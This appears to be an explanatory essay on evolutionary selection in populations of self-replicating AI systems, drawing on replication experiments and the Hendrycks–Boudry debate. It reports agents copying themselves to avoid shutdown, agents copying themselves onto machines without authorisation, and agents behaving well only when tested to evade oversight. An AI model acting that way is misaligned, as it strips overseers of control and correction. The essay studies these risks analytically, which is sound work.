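# Selection for Resource Acquisition in Populations of Self-Replicating AI Systems

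## What natural selection requires and what AI systems consume

A self-replicating AI system uses hardware and energy from its surroundings to produce further working AI systems, either by copying itself or by building successors. Such a system and all its descendants form a lineage. Suppose two lineages draw power from the same grid and get chips from the same factories, but one secures somewhat more of both, perhaps because it pays more, wastes less, or runs where electricity is cheap. The extra hardware lets it run more copies. If those copies inherit the traits that secured the hardware, they will also secure more, and the lineage will make up a growing share of all AI systems.

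Biologists have a well-developed theory of natural selection in organisms, and some have begun to apply it to AI. The theory bears on whether populations of AI systems would spread toward the places richest in energy and raw material, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber forecasts, and on which traits competition for those resources would favour. It also bears on whether the population would, in the long run, contain one kind of system or many, and whether it would settle or keep changing.

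### When selection happens

The most cited statement of what natural selection requires is in *The Units of Selection* (1970), where the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population changes. None of the principles requires genes, and Lewontin remarks that cultural inheritance would work as well as biological inheritance, which is why the principles can be applied to software.

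The third principle is stricter than necessary. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a population in which tall individuals have more offspring and height is inherited. The next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring individuals have. So natural selection can change a population without the reproductive advantage being inherited, as long as the trait is. Most later versions of the list therefore name variation, heredity and differential reproduction.

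Even the amended list has a gap, which the philosopher Samir Okasha identified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes the problem, which is that the parents that leave many offspring may not be the parents whose offspring resemble them. For example, some AI systems that are good at getting hardware might use it to build many successors, each redesigned from scratch, while others equally good at getting hardware copy themselves faithfully but rarely. Across the whole population, skill at getting hardware would then correlate with number of offspring, and offspring would on average resemble their parents, but the skill might still fail to spread.

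Fitness is the expected number of viable descendants a system leaves, where viable means able to reproduce in turn. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a study in which small language models produced offspring, Hintze (2026) counts only viable offspring because a copy that cannot reproduce adds nothing to later generations. Descendants must also be counted over a set period of time. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that both split in two, one every day and the other every two days. Each individual has exactly two offspring, so the types would be equally fit if only offspring were counted, yet the faster type takes over.

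Richard Dawkins defines a replicator as anything of which copies are made. The weights of a language model, which are the numbers adjusted by training, fit this definition because a computer can copy the file. But selection does not require replicators in this strict sense. On Godfrey-Smith's account, it is enough for offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the population, so a system that builds a modified successor can be under selection too.

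A selection pressure is a feature of the surroundings that makes systems with one trait leave more descendants than systems with another. Lewontin describes an example from Sol Spiegelman's laboratory, where strands of RNA multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. Another mutant from the same work multiplied faster than the original strand when the building blocks of RNA were in short supply, a very simple example of selection for coping with scarce resources.

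### Selection without intention

RNA has no aims, and claims that AI systems "seek" power or hardware need not imply that those systems have any. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that gets inside an ant and drives it to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke does not plan this. The behaviour spread because flukes that affected ants in this way left more offspring. Hendrycks argues that AI systems could likewise come to behave as though they were maximising their own spread without intending to.

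There is now some experimental evidence that selection can make AI agents use fewer resources. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of twenty agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. Each round, every agent earned 100 units of currency for answering an arithmetic problem. In one version of the market, it also paid one unit for each token (roughly, a word fragment) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero were replaced by new ones, each with a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory from one round to the next. Even so, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160 over 25 rounds, and some prompts came to include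 lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In a control without payments, where agents dropped out at random, the average answer grew from 310 tokens to 383, so rewording alone does not explain the shorter answers.

The experiment shows that a price on a resource can change a population of language-model agents even when none of them knows the price exists. It was a small experiment, and because the researchers' own program removed and replaced the agents, it does not show whether agents would reproduce or compete on their own.

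### Growth with and without a ceiling

If every member of a population reproduces at the same constant rate $r$, the population grows exponentially:

$$N(t) = N_0 e^{rt}$$

Here $N_0$ is the starting number, and the doubling time is $\ln 2 / r$. Small differences in $r$ compound over time. Suppose two lineages start with one system each, and one doubles every 12 months and the other every 10. After ten years, the slower lineage has doubled ten times, to 1,024 systems, and the faster one has doubled twelve times, to 4,096, or 80% of the total. The ratio between them doubles every five years, so after twenty years it is 16 to 1.

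Natural selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds in more broth than they can use. Selection is already under way, though neither strain takes anything from the other. This is a problem for arguments that go directly from "AI systems will evolve" to "AI systems will evolve to grab resources". While resources are plentiful, selection favors whatever multiplies fastest, and acquiring more resources helps only as far as it speeds up multiplication.

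Plenty does not last under exponential growth, of course. The standard way to add a limit is the logistic equation:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

$K$ is the carrying capacity, the largest population that a given flow of resources can sustain. When $N$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth stops when $N$ reaches $K$, because the bracket is then zero. *Wildebeest in the Serengeti* (Stratton, 2012) fits the curve to a real herd. After cattle vaccination rid the region of a virus, the herd grew from about 200,000 to over a million, then levelled off around 1975 at roughly 1.2 million. The fit is only decent. The herd rose above the curve during a run of wet years and fell well below it in the drought of 1994, because the equation represents the food supply only through $K$, which is fixed.

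Suppose the two AI lineages share one ceiling, with enough power and chips for 5,120 systems in all. The bracket now contains the combined population and slows both lineages by the same factor. They level off permanently at 4,096 and 1,024 systems, so the larger lineage has the same 80% share as before. In the simplest textbook model, selection stops when resources run out.

That result comes from an assumption hidden in the way the equation is written. Mallet, in *The struggle for existence*, argues that $K$ has misled ecologists for decades, because it looks like a fixed stock of resources when it is only the population size at which growth happens to stop. Mallet prefers the older form

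$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = r - \alpha N$$

in which the left side is growth per head, a measure of fitness, and $\alpha$ is the amount by which each additional member slows everyone down. The carrying capacity is then $r/\alpha$, a product of the population's own traits as well as its surroundings. Two lineages can differ in $\alpha$. If one of them can still grow at a density where the other has stalled, it will go on to displace the other, even if it was the slower of the two when there was room to spare. So scarcity can change which trait wins, from copying quickly to getting by in a crowd.

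The number of AI systems that the available resources could support would also change over time. A new power station would raise that limit, as a wet year does for wildebeest, and a lineage able to build power stations could raise the limit itself.

### What an AI system uses up

Hintze argues, against some critics, that software can be a self-replicator even though it depends on machines it did not make. Every known organism also needs building blocks, energy and space from outside, and a virus relies on its host's entire metabolism. It is more useful to ask what an AI system needs and which of those things it loses when a rival uses them.

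| Resource | What it is for | What a rival's use takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Running the chips | The same kilowatt-hour; new generation adds to the supply |
| Cooling | Carrying off the heat | Capacity at that site, and little elsewhere |
| Chips | Running systems and training new ones | Machine time; the chip survives and can change hands |
| Raw materials | Chips, buildings, power lines | The ore, until someone recycles it |
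| Factories | Turning materials into hardware | Places in the production queue |
| Money | Buying any of the above from people who sell it | The customer's payment; heavy buying also raises prices |
| Permission | Accounts, contracts, permits, an operator's consent | Usually nothing, unless someone caps the total |

A system that keeps running without reproducing needs the first three, someone's permission, and usually money to pay for them. Reproduction takes additional resources, and the amount depends on the method. Hintze's estimates range from a file copy to days of processor time for a parent that teaches its offspring. Once a population has filled the existing hardware, it can grow only if somebody builds more, which requires materials and factories.

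The table omits a system's design because a rival's use does not diminish it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the enormous cost of training a system over millions of instances, because software is easy to duplicate. Once a system has been trained, the scarce resource is therefore the computing capacity to run it.

Humans also use most of the resources in the table. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any AI system that copies itself efficiently will "sooner or later" take away things that people need in order to live. People and AI systems do both use electricity, at least. But the prediction holds only if nobody restrains the copying and supply fails to keep ahead of the population, and biology doesn't guarantee either condition.

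Permission is the unusual item on this list because wild animals do not need anyone's consent to breed. Farm animals do, and most of today's AI systems likewise need human consent to replicate. Permission is also the only item that people can withhold without touching the power supply or the machines.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case that selection would push AI systems toward acquiring resources looks like this:

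1. AI systems reproduce: they produce further working AI systems.
2. They differ from one another, and their successors inherit some of the differences.
3. No one controls which of them reproduce.
4. Resources limit how many can reproduce.
5. The traits that successors inherit include traits that help to obtain resources.
6. Selection lasts long enough to matter.

If all six hold, lineages that are better at getting energy and hardware will come to make up most of the population.

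The first two, together with unequal reproduction, are Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks thinks AI development will easily satisfy them, since developers already adapt new models from old ones and AI systems might in future use computing resources to create others. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in the host machine. They grant that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

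The sharpest disagreement is over premise 3. *Evolvable AI*, an earlier paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes breeder settings, where humans decide which systems reproduce, from ecosystem settings, where open competition decides. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that the paper overstates how close AI is to the ecosystem setting, which is the dangerous one. If premise 3 turned out to be false, selection would continue, but breeders would select for whatever they wanted, which might or might not include an ability to acquire hardware.

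Selection among Lewontin's bacteria does not require premise 4, but the argument about resources does. Premise 5 is narrower than premise 2 and easy to overlook. AI systems could differ in many heritable ways and still all receive their chips from the same purchasing department on the same terms. A lineage could also have a lot of hardware because it happened to start in the right data center, and pass that hardware on without having any particular ability to acquire more.

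The two lineages with doubling times of 10 and 12 months illustrate what "long enough" means in premise 6. If they start out equal in size, the faster one takes 33 years to reach 99% of the total. With doubling times of 10 and 12 days, it would take about 13 months. In either case the faster lineage has to double about forty times, growing by a factor of about a trillion, and power and chips would almost certainly run out first. Most of any takeover would therefore have to happen after the population had reached the limit set by those resources, as some systems shut down or lost their hardware and others replaced them.

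## How AI systems can reproduce, and which copies can evolve

The first two premises are that AI systems produce further working systems and that the successors inherit differences. An AI system could satisfy the first premise without the second. Copying its own files is the way to reproduce that takes the fewest resources, but it creates no new differences.

### A description used twice

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. If the machine worked from complete plans, the new machine would need plans too, so the plans would have to contain a set of plans, which would have to contain another set, without end. Von Neumann avoided this problem by having the machine use a single description twice. The machine first follows the description as instructions to build a new machine. Then it duplicates the description, without interpreting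 it, and puts the duplicate inside the new machine. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

Under this arrangement, mistakes in copying the description matter for evolution because they can be inherited, whereas a mistake during construction affects only the machine being built. A machine with a miscopied description passes the error to its descendants if it can still reproduce.

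A language model cannot normally read its own weights, so it cannot simply write itself out. Hintze compares five ways in which one could reproduce all the same:

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Where new variation comes from | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | A file copy |
| A genome that trains its offspring | A text that serves as both program and training data | Errors as the parent writes out the text | Training a small model |
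| Weights as genome | The weights, slightly altered | Random changes by a program that the model writes | A file copy |
| Teaching | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors as the parent writes out the genome | Billions of tokens and days of processor time |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the texts | One round of extra training |

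### Exact copies

A language model agent with tools for running commands can copy its own weight file and start the copy as a new system. Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), then 32 agents in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). All 32 agents used models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself in a second isolated environment on the same server, without explaining how. The agent had to log in, transfer its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the program that lets the model act. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two succeeded seven times, and one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times.

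Success rates rose with models' general ability. All the models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what newer models could do with access to their own weights. In a separate scenario, some agents learned during an unrelated task that humans intended to shut them down, and then copied themselves without being instructed to. In later experiments cited by Müller and colleagues, AI systems copied themselves onto other machines without authorisation.

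Copying of this kind supports premise 1 but not premise 2. If a model copies its weight file a million times, all the copies have the same weights, so none has an inherited advantage. Whichever copies reproduce, the next generation will have those weights too. Selection could still act between two different models that both copied themselves exactly. The one that copied faster would take over, like the faster of the two lineages with doubling times of 10 and 12 months. Selection would then stop, because all the remaining copies would have the same weights.

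However, an AI system can change between copies even when its weights are copied exactly, because weights are only part of the system. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested also had to transfer their program code, including the file with their prompt, and an edit to that file would pass to later copies. In the simulated market, prompts evolved without any change in the weights.

### A genome that trains its offspring

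The weights themselves can evolve only if something varies them. Hintze's main experiments vary them using von Neumann's scheme, with very small language models that do little except reproduce.

The description, or genome, is a text of 1,791 characters that is also a Python program. The computer runs the program, which trains a new model only on the text of the genome. The computer then prompts the trained model with the phrase "Let there be life!" and the model writes out the genome one character at a time. That output is the genome of the next generation. The model picks each character by probability, so it occasionally picks a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

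Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. None of the others worked, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. One mutant garbled the name of the file where it was supposed to save its model, so the computer could not find the model. To test whether offspring would inherit a harmless mutation, Hintze added about a thousand characters of comments, which Python ignores. One mutant then had "evs." instead of "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

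Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the genome, not Hintze. When Hintze gave other models a description of the environment and asked for a replicator, five of nine flagship models and two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters produced one that worked. None of eighteen other models, which Hintze ran on local hardware, did.

The next experiment tested whether selection could improve such a replicator. This required mutations that changed a model slightly instead of breaking it, so Hintze added 48 "gene" lines. Each does a small piece of arithmetic, and together they set the size of the network, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and a few other quantities. If a mutation turns a gene into nonsense, the program skips that line. Hintze also gave the ancestor a low learning rate to make it bad at copying. It memorised its genome so poorly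 that only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

A population contained 100 of these models. In every generation each one received the same budget of computation, $B$. Its own training used up an amount $C$, and each offspring cost a fixed amount $R$, so the number of offspring was

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B - C}{R} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and a model whose training used up the whole budget had none. $B$ was 40 trillion arithmetic operations and $R$ was one trillion. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for its own training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The offspring of all the models went into a common pool, from which the program drew the next 100 at random. Nobody scored the models. One could increase its share of the next generation only by having more offspring in the pool or by having more that worked.

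The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 working models out of 100 in each of the first three generations after the ancestors. It then recovered, and by generation 16 copy fidelity had risen from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations were responsible, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. Each mutation deleted a line break, which fused two genes into one unreadable line and switched both genes off.

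| Model | Own training (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the mutation that widened the network | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the further mutation that raised the learning rate | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The wider network was more expensive to train and had fewer offspring than the ancestor. It spread anyway, because far more of them worked.

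This is good evidence that language models can meet all of Lewontin's conditions, though it comes from one population whose ancestor had an easily repaired flaw. It isn't evidence about resource acquisition, because every model received a budget of 40 trillion operations regardless of what it did. Selection could favor models that used computation well, but not models that obtained more of it. An experiment on premise 5 would have to let the budget depend on inherited traits.

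### What selection keeps

In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by speed alone, with each model's chance of reproducing proportional to $1/C$. By generation 17, a mutant with badly damaged genes filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. It barely trained its model, so it was extremely fast but sterile, and the population was extinct in generation 18. Under the budget rule this mutant could not have taken over, because none of its offspring would have worked. It spread in this run because the program used speed as a proxy for fitness, even when the fastest models could not produce working offspring.

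Hintze also followed single lineages for hundreds of steps, at each step testing two offspring and continuing with the fitter one. In one lineage, fitness was

$$F = \frac{A^2}{C}$$

where $A$ is the share of a model's offspring that work and $C$ is now the average cost of training. A sterile model therefore scores zero however cheap it is. The lineage cut its cost per copy from 60 trillion operations to 0.0026 trillion, more than 20,000-fold. Along the way it lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the pieces before it. A model that only has to recite one fixed text can do without attention, as it is enough to store which character belongs at which position.

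The same lineage carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce in its comments. The story did not improve fitness and made every copy take more resources to produce. Over 300 steps, it shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Another lineage could at first answer 100 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. The answers did not affect its fitness, and after 300 steps it could answer 84. In a third lineage, fitness was the score in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The lineage played the game perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one processor. Its genome set a much higher mutation rate for the 64 characters that controlled play than for the rest of its code. Hintze expects that it would have adapted much more slowly without this difference.

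So selection in these lineages improved whatever affected reproduction rather than general ability, and the rest decayed, sometimes including parts of the copying machinery. This result may not apply directly to large models, because a system that has to earn money or outbid rivals for chips has far more use for general ability than one that recites a text. But a lineage limited only by the resources copying takes could become simpler as it evolved.

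### Weights that mutate

Training every offspring from scratch is the most compute-intensive part of this scheme, so Hintze tried to avoid it by treating the weights themselves as the genome. In this version, the model writes a program that copies the model's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. The program also contains the controller for the block-catching game, and models that play better are more likely to become parents.

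Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The surviving models' average success rate rose only from 50% of trials to 57–60%, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Code for copying made up 1,430 of the 2,030 characters that a model wrote, so a mutation that changed the text usually damaged the code. The damage accumulated faster than selection could remove it, which biologists call mutational meltdown.

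Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived because their models began copying themselves without mutation. In each population, nearly all the working models had come to write a # in the middle of the line of code that alters the weights. Python ignores whatever follows a # on a line, so these models copied their weights exactly. They took over because none of their offspring carried a lethal mutation. Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, and all 80 populations in that follow-up died out.

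Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection usually favours accurate copying, even where more variation would help in the long term. Organisms still make some errors because accurate copying takes resources and chance limits how far selection can reduce the error rate. Software can reduce its error rate to zero, so selection may remove the variation that it needs, though this would not necessarily end evolution permanently.

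### Teaching a child model

The models in these experiments had at most about 1.2 million parameters. A full-sized language model cannot encode its knowledge in a genome, because that knowledge comes from trillions of words that it does not store verbatim. It could instead generate a large amount of text to train its offspring from scratch.

Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a 0.6-billion-parameter model and one of the smallest language models available. It was too small to write a replicator, so Hintze first trained it to recite one. The child had the same architecture as the parent but started from random weights. It learned to match the parent's predictions on text the parent had generated, and it also trained periodically on the genome.

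The child acquired the genome far more easily than its parent's knowledge. After about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes the child wrote out worked. After two billion, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on standard tests. (If guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, a third of the margin means a score of 35%.) Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the margin, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so it is unclear whether more training would close the gap.

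Making the child took about three days on a consumer graphics card, or two days on a rented data-center chip for $100 to $200. But selection requires many copies, and Hintze estimates that making 100 children with five times as much training would take four and a half years on one consumer card. The smallest model that managed to write a replicator, at 27 billion parameters, is also 45 times the size of the one that Hintze could afford to copy by teaching.

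Further generations would probably lose more. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies population genetics to models that learn from other models' output. In the simplest version, a model's knowledge is a set of items, each with some probability of turning up in what the model writes. The child sees a sample of $n$ items and takes over the frequencies in that sample. Diversity $H$, the chance that two randomly drawn items differ, then shrinks on average as

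$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

after $t$ generations. This is the formula for genetic drift, the random loss of variants from a small population. With $n = 200$, overall diversity takes about 138 generations to halve, but rare items vanish much sooner. An item that makes up one in a thousand of the parent's outputs has an 82% chance of being absent from the child's sample, and if it is absent, the child cannot pass it on.

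Fresh data from outside the lineage slow the loss of diversity. In Gilestro's model, what matters is the number of real examples in each generation, not their share of the total. When real examples are a small minority, one per generation preserves two thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95%. Keeping a particular rare item takes far more real examples. An item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples needs roughly 10,000 of them in every generation to have even a 63% chance of appearing. Some real networks lost diversity faster than the model predicts and others more slowly, but real data helped in every case. A lineage that reproduced by teaching would therefore need a supply of data about the world, as well as chips and power.

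A student model can also pick up a teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes. In one example, a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers starts to favour cats. This would be heritable variation that nobody could find by reading the training data. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, a child model trained by updating all its weights might not be affected.

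### Copying and fine-tuning

Hintze's remaining mode avoids most of these problems. The model copies its weights, which preserves everything it has learned, and then trains the copy a little more on a collection of texts. The offspring inherits both the weights and the texts, and can alter the texts before it reproduces. Making a copy takes one round of fine-tuning, which requires much less computation than training from scratch. Hintze did not test this mode and knows of no one who has tried the whole cycle, although other researchers have built parts of it, including models that write their own fine-tuning data. For large models, this mode looks like the most plausible route to heritable variation. Hintze would call it "Lamarckian self-modification", because offspring would inherit what their parents had learned, which biological offspring mostly do not.

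Developers already do something similar by hand when they download a model, fine-tune it and publish the result, which others fine-tune again. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the resulting family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. One tree, descended from an IBM model, had 147 members in five generations. Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did, as Godfrey-Smith's account of selection requires.

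One difference from biological inheritance was that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. The changes were not random. Descendants tended to drop support for other languages in favour of English, for instance, and to switch to more permissive licences. Laufer and colleagues suggest that markets and developers' habits lead many descendants to change in the same ways. They measured resemblance using the descriptions attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and intended task, so their results are weak evidence about whether behaviour is inherited, and in every case a human decided to make the copy.

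Some of these models have more than one parent, because developers can merge models by averaging their weights. In Gilestro's experiments, models merged from specialists outperformed all of their parents. Sexual reproduction similarly combines useful traits that arose in separate lineages. Merging would give AI systems a source of new variation even if each copied itself exactly.

### Successors built in laboratories

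AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated with humans on more than 90%, though none of the work measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

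AI assistance appears to be speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining the company, and Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

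Whether this is reproduction depends on what the successor inherits from the model that helped to build it. In von Neumann's terms, the description is the company's code, training methods and data, which the company keeps from one model to the next and interprets by running the training. Claude can alter this description. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Models also generate training data, and Gilestro cites documented cases in which other models produced over 98% of the data used to shape a leading model's behaviour.

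A model that helps program its successor does not necessarily pass on its traits. If a different model had done the same work and passed the same tests, and the successor would have come out the same, then the successor inherited nothing specific to the model that programmed it. Training data are a more likely route of inheritance, because a model's habits leave traces in the text it generates, and a successor trained on that text may acquire them. If an AI system chose its successor's goals, it would be even more reasonable to call it the parent. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude remained well behind humans at choosing goals and that AI could not yet design its own successor autonomously.

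For now, successive models from one company resemble each other largely because the same company made them. They are a lineage of products whose description people and AI systems revise together. Differences between companies' methods can persist and spread, so there may be selection among those methods even if no model is the parent of the next.

### A system that grows without offspring

The hardest case for the evolutionary argument is a single AI system that never reproduces but grows by adding hardware that it buys or builds. Its fitness is zero by the definition used so far, even if it ends up running most of the world's chips.

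Some philosophers and biologists think that definition is too narrow. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) simulates two types of unit, A and B, that have no offspring. Their surroundings produce them at random, much as the pores of a deep-sea vent might produce molecules. While a unit exists, it can change its surroundings so that they later produce more of its type. At regular intervals the program destroys every unit but leaves these changes in place.

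In one run the surroundings initially produced B twice as fast as A, but only A could alter them. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after two of these extinctions. B could offset this advantage by lasting longer. When A altered the surroundings twice as effectively as B but B lasted twice as long, the two ended up about equally common. When the researchers doubled A's effect again, A dominated. They also tried a grid of 100 separate locations, where only one produced A at the start and a few units could drift to neighbouring locations. After 35 extinctions, A had taken over almost the entire grid.

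Papale and colleagues conclude that selection requires units that differ in ways that affect their success, and some process that keeps the mix of types fairly stable over time, but does not require parents and offspring. On this view, a unit's fitness is its capacity to increase the share of units like itself.

This broader definition covers AI systems that grow and compete for the same chips and power. If one of five such systems is better at turning its income into new data centers, its share of all AI hardware will rise, and a trait that helps acquire resources will become more common without anything reproducing. The analogy with the simulation is reasonably close, since each new data center is a new unit that the economy supplies because of what the existing ones have earned.

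This is a weak form of selection, though. No new types arise in the simulation, so it can show which existing type prevails but not how a better one might develop. Papale and colleagues also require a population large enough that luck does not decide the outcome, and with only five systems, one fire, lawsuit or bad investment could eliminate the best one.

If there is only one system, selection between systems does not apply even on the broader definition, because the system has no competitors. It may still grow enormously, and it may seek more hardware because its designers or its own plans call for it, but selection would not be the cause. Selection can still occur within a single system if it tries out several versions of its own components and keeps the ones that perform best, since those versions form a population.

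## Who decides which AI systems reproduce

Outside a few experiments, people decide which AI systems reproduce. Companies choose which models to release and how many copies to run, and users choose which ones to download. So the third premise, that no one controls which systems reproduce, is false for now. Some researchers expect competition to make it true, or think human control already matters little because competitive pressure determines how people use it. Others compare AI systems to dogs, which people have kept friendly for thousands of years by deciding which ones breed.

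### Selfishness and competition

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition among companies and states weakens human direction.

"Selfish" here is a technical term for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. When a male lion kills a rival's cubs, their mother is ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last. Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AI agents "don't break the law" and others tell theirs "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the looser rule have all the options of law-abiding agents, plus some profitable illegal ones. Hendrycks expects them to do better and therefore to spread.

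Hendrycks points out that an agent that is selfish in this sense might spread further by giving up some of its resources to create other agents than by hoarding. Selection for selfishness would therefore favour acquiring hardware only if that hardware ended up running more systems of the same kind.

The claim about competition rests mostly on a hypothetical story. In it, a company has an AI system write advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year without mistakes, checking its work looks like a waste of money, so the company tells it to plan whole campaigns and gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose customers to those that don't. Armies face a harsher choice, since commanders who believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but are certain to lose the war without them, may well accept that risk.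 Hendrycks also cites the history of AI, in which developers gave up transparent programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue for neural networks that performed better but nobody fully understood.

Hendrycks argues that people are rarely free to choose the safe systems, because they have to pick whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection" even though humans make every decision, and only global coordination could remove the competitive pressure.

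The economist Tyler Cowen, unconvinced, asks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* why Hendrycks offers verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. Cowen wants any such model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and he says few people want ruthless assistants. He also wants it to include contracts that reward an AI system for doing what people want, like those employers use with staff.

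A very simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose owners copy AI systems in proportion to what they earn. Systems that cut corners earn a fraction $g$ more than honest ones, but in every round the owners catch and retire a fraction $d$ of them. The ratio of corner-cutting systems to honest ones then grows only if

$$(1+g)(1-d) > 1$$

If cutting corners raises earnings by 10%, owners have to catch about 9% of the corner-cutting systems each round to stop them from spreading. If owners catch only 5%, corner-cutters grow from 1% to 50% of the population in about 104 rounds. If they catch 15%, the ratio of corner-cutters to honest systems halves about every ten rounds.

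In these terms, Cowen thinks $g$ is often negative, because customers dislike ruthlessness, and that good contracts can lower it further. Hendrycks thinks competition raises $g$ and lowers $d$, since companies save money on oversight and capable systems may learn to behave well when tested. Neither of them measures $g$ or $d$. The answer probably also differs between industries.

### The domestication reply

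In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. AI development does satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but those are broad enough to cover dog breeding, whereas the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, which nobody selects. Dog breeding is also differential reproduction of a heritable trait, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, roughly the opposite of selfish, by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing.

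Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, or were when Boudry and Friederich wrote. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and making slightly altered copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space to show how far AI development is from evolution in the wild. The space places populations along several dimensions, with textbook cases of natural selection in one corner, rather than classifying them as evolving by natural selection or not.

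| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals and from older models |
| Source of variation | Copying errors and recombination | Largely engineers' plans |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and breeding in the wild | People, by criteria they choose |

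The first three rows offer little reassurance. Bacteria also take up genes from neighbours that are not their parents, which helps antibiotic resistance spread faster. Better-planned changes could likewise make an AI lineage adapt faster. Boudry and Friederich agree that the last row matters most, because the factor it describes determines which traits spread.

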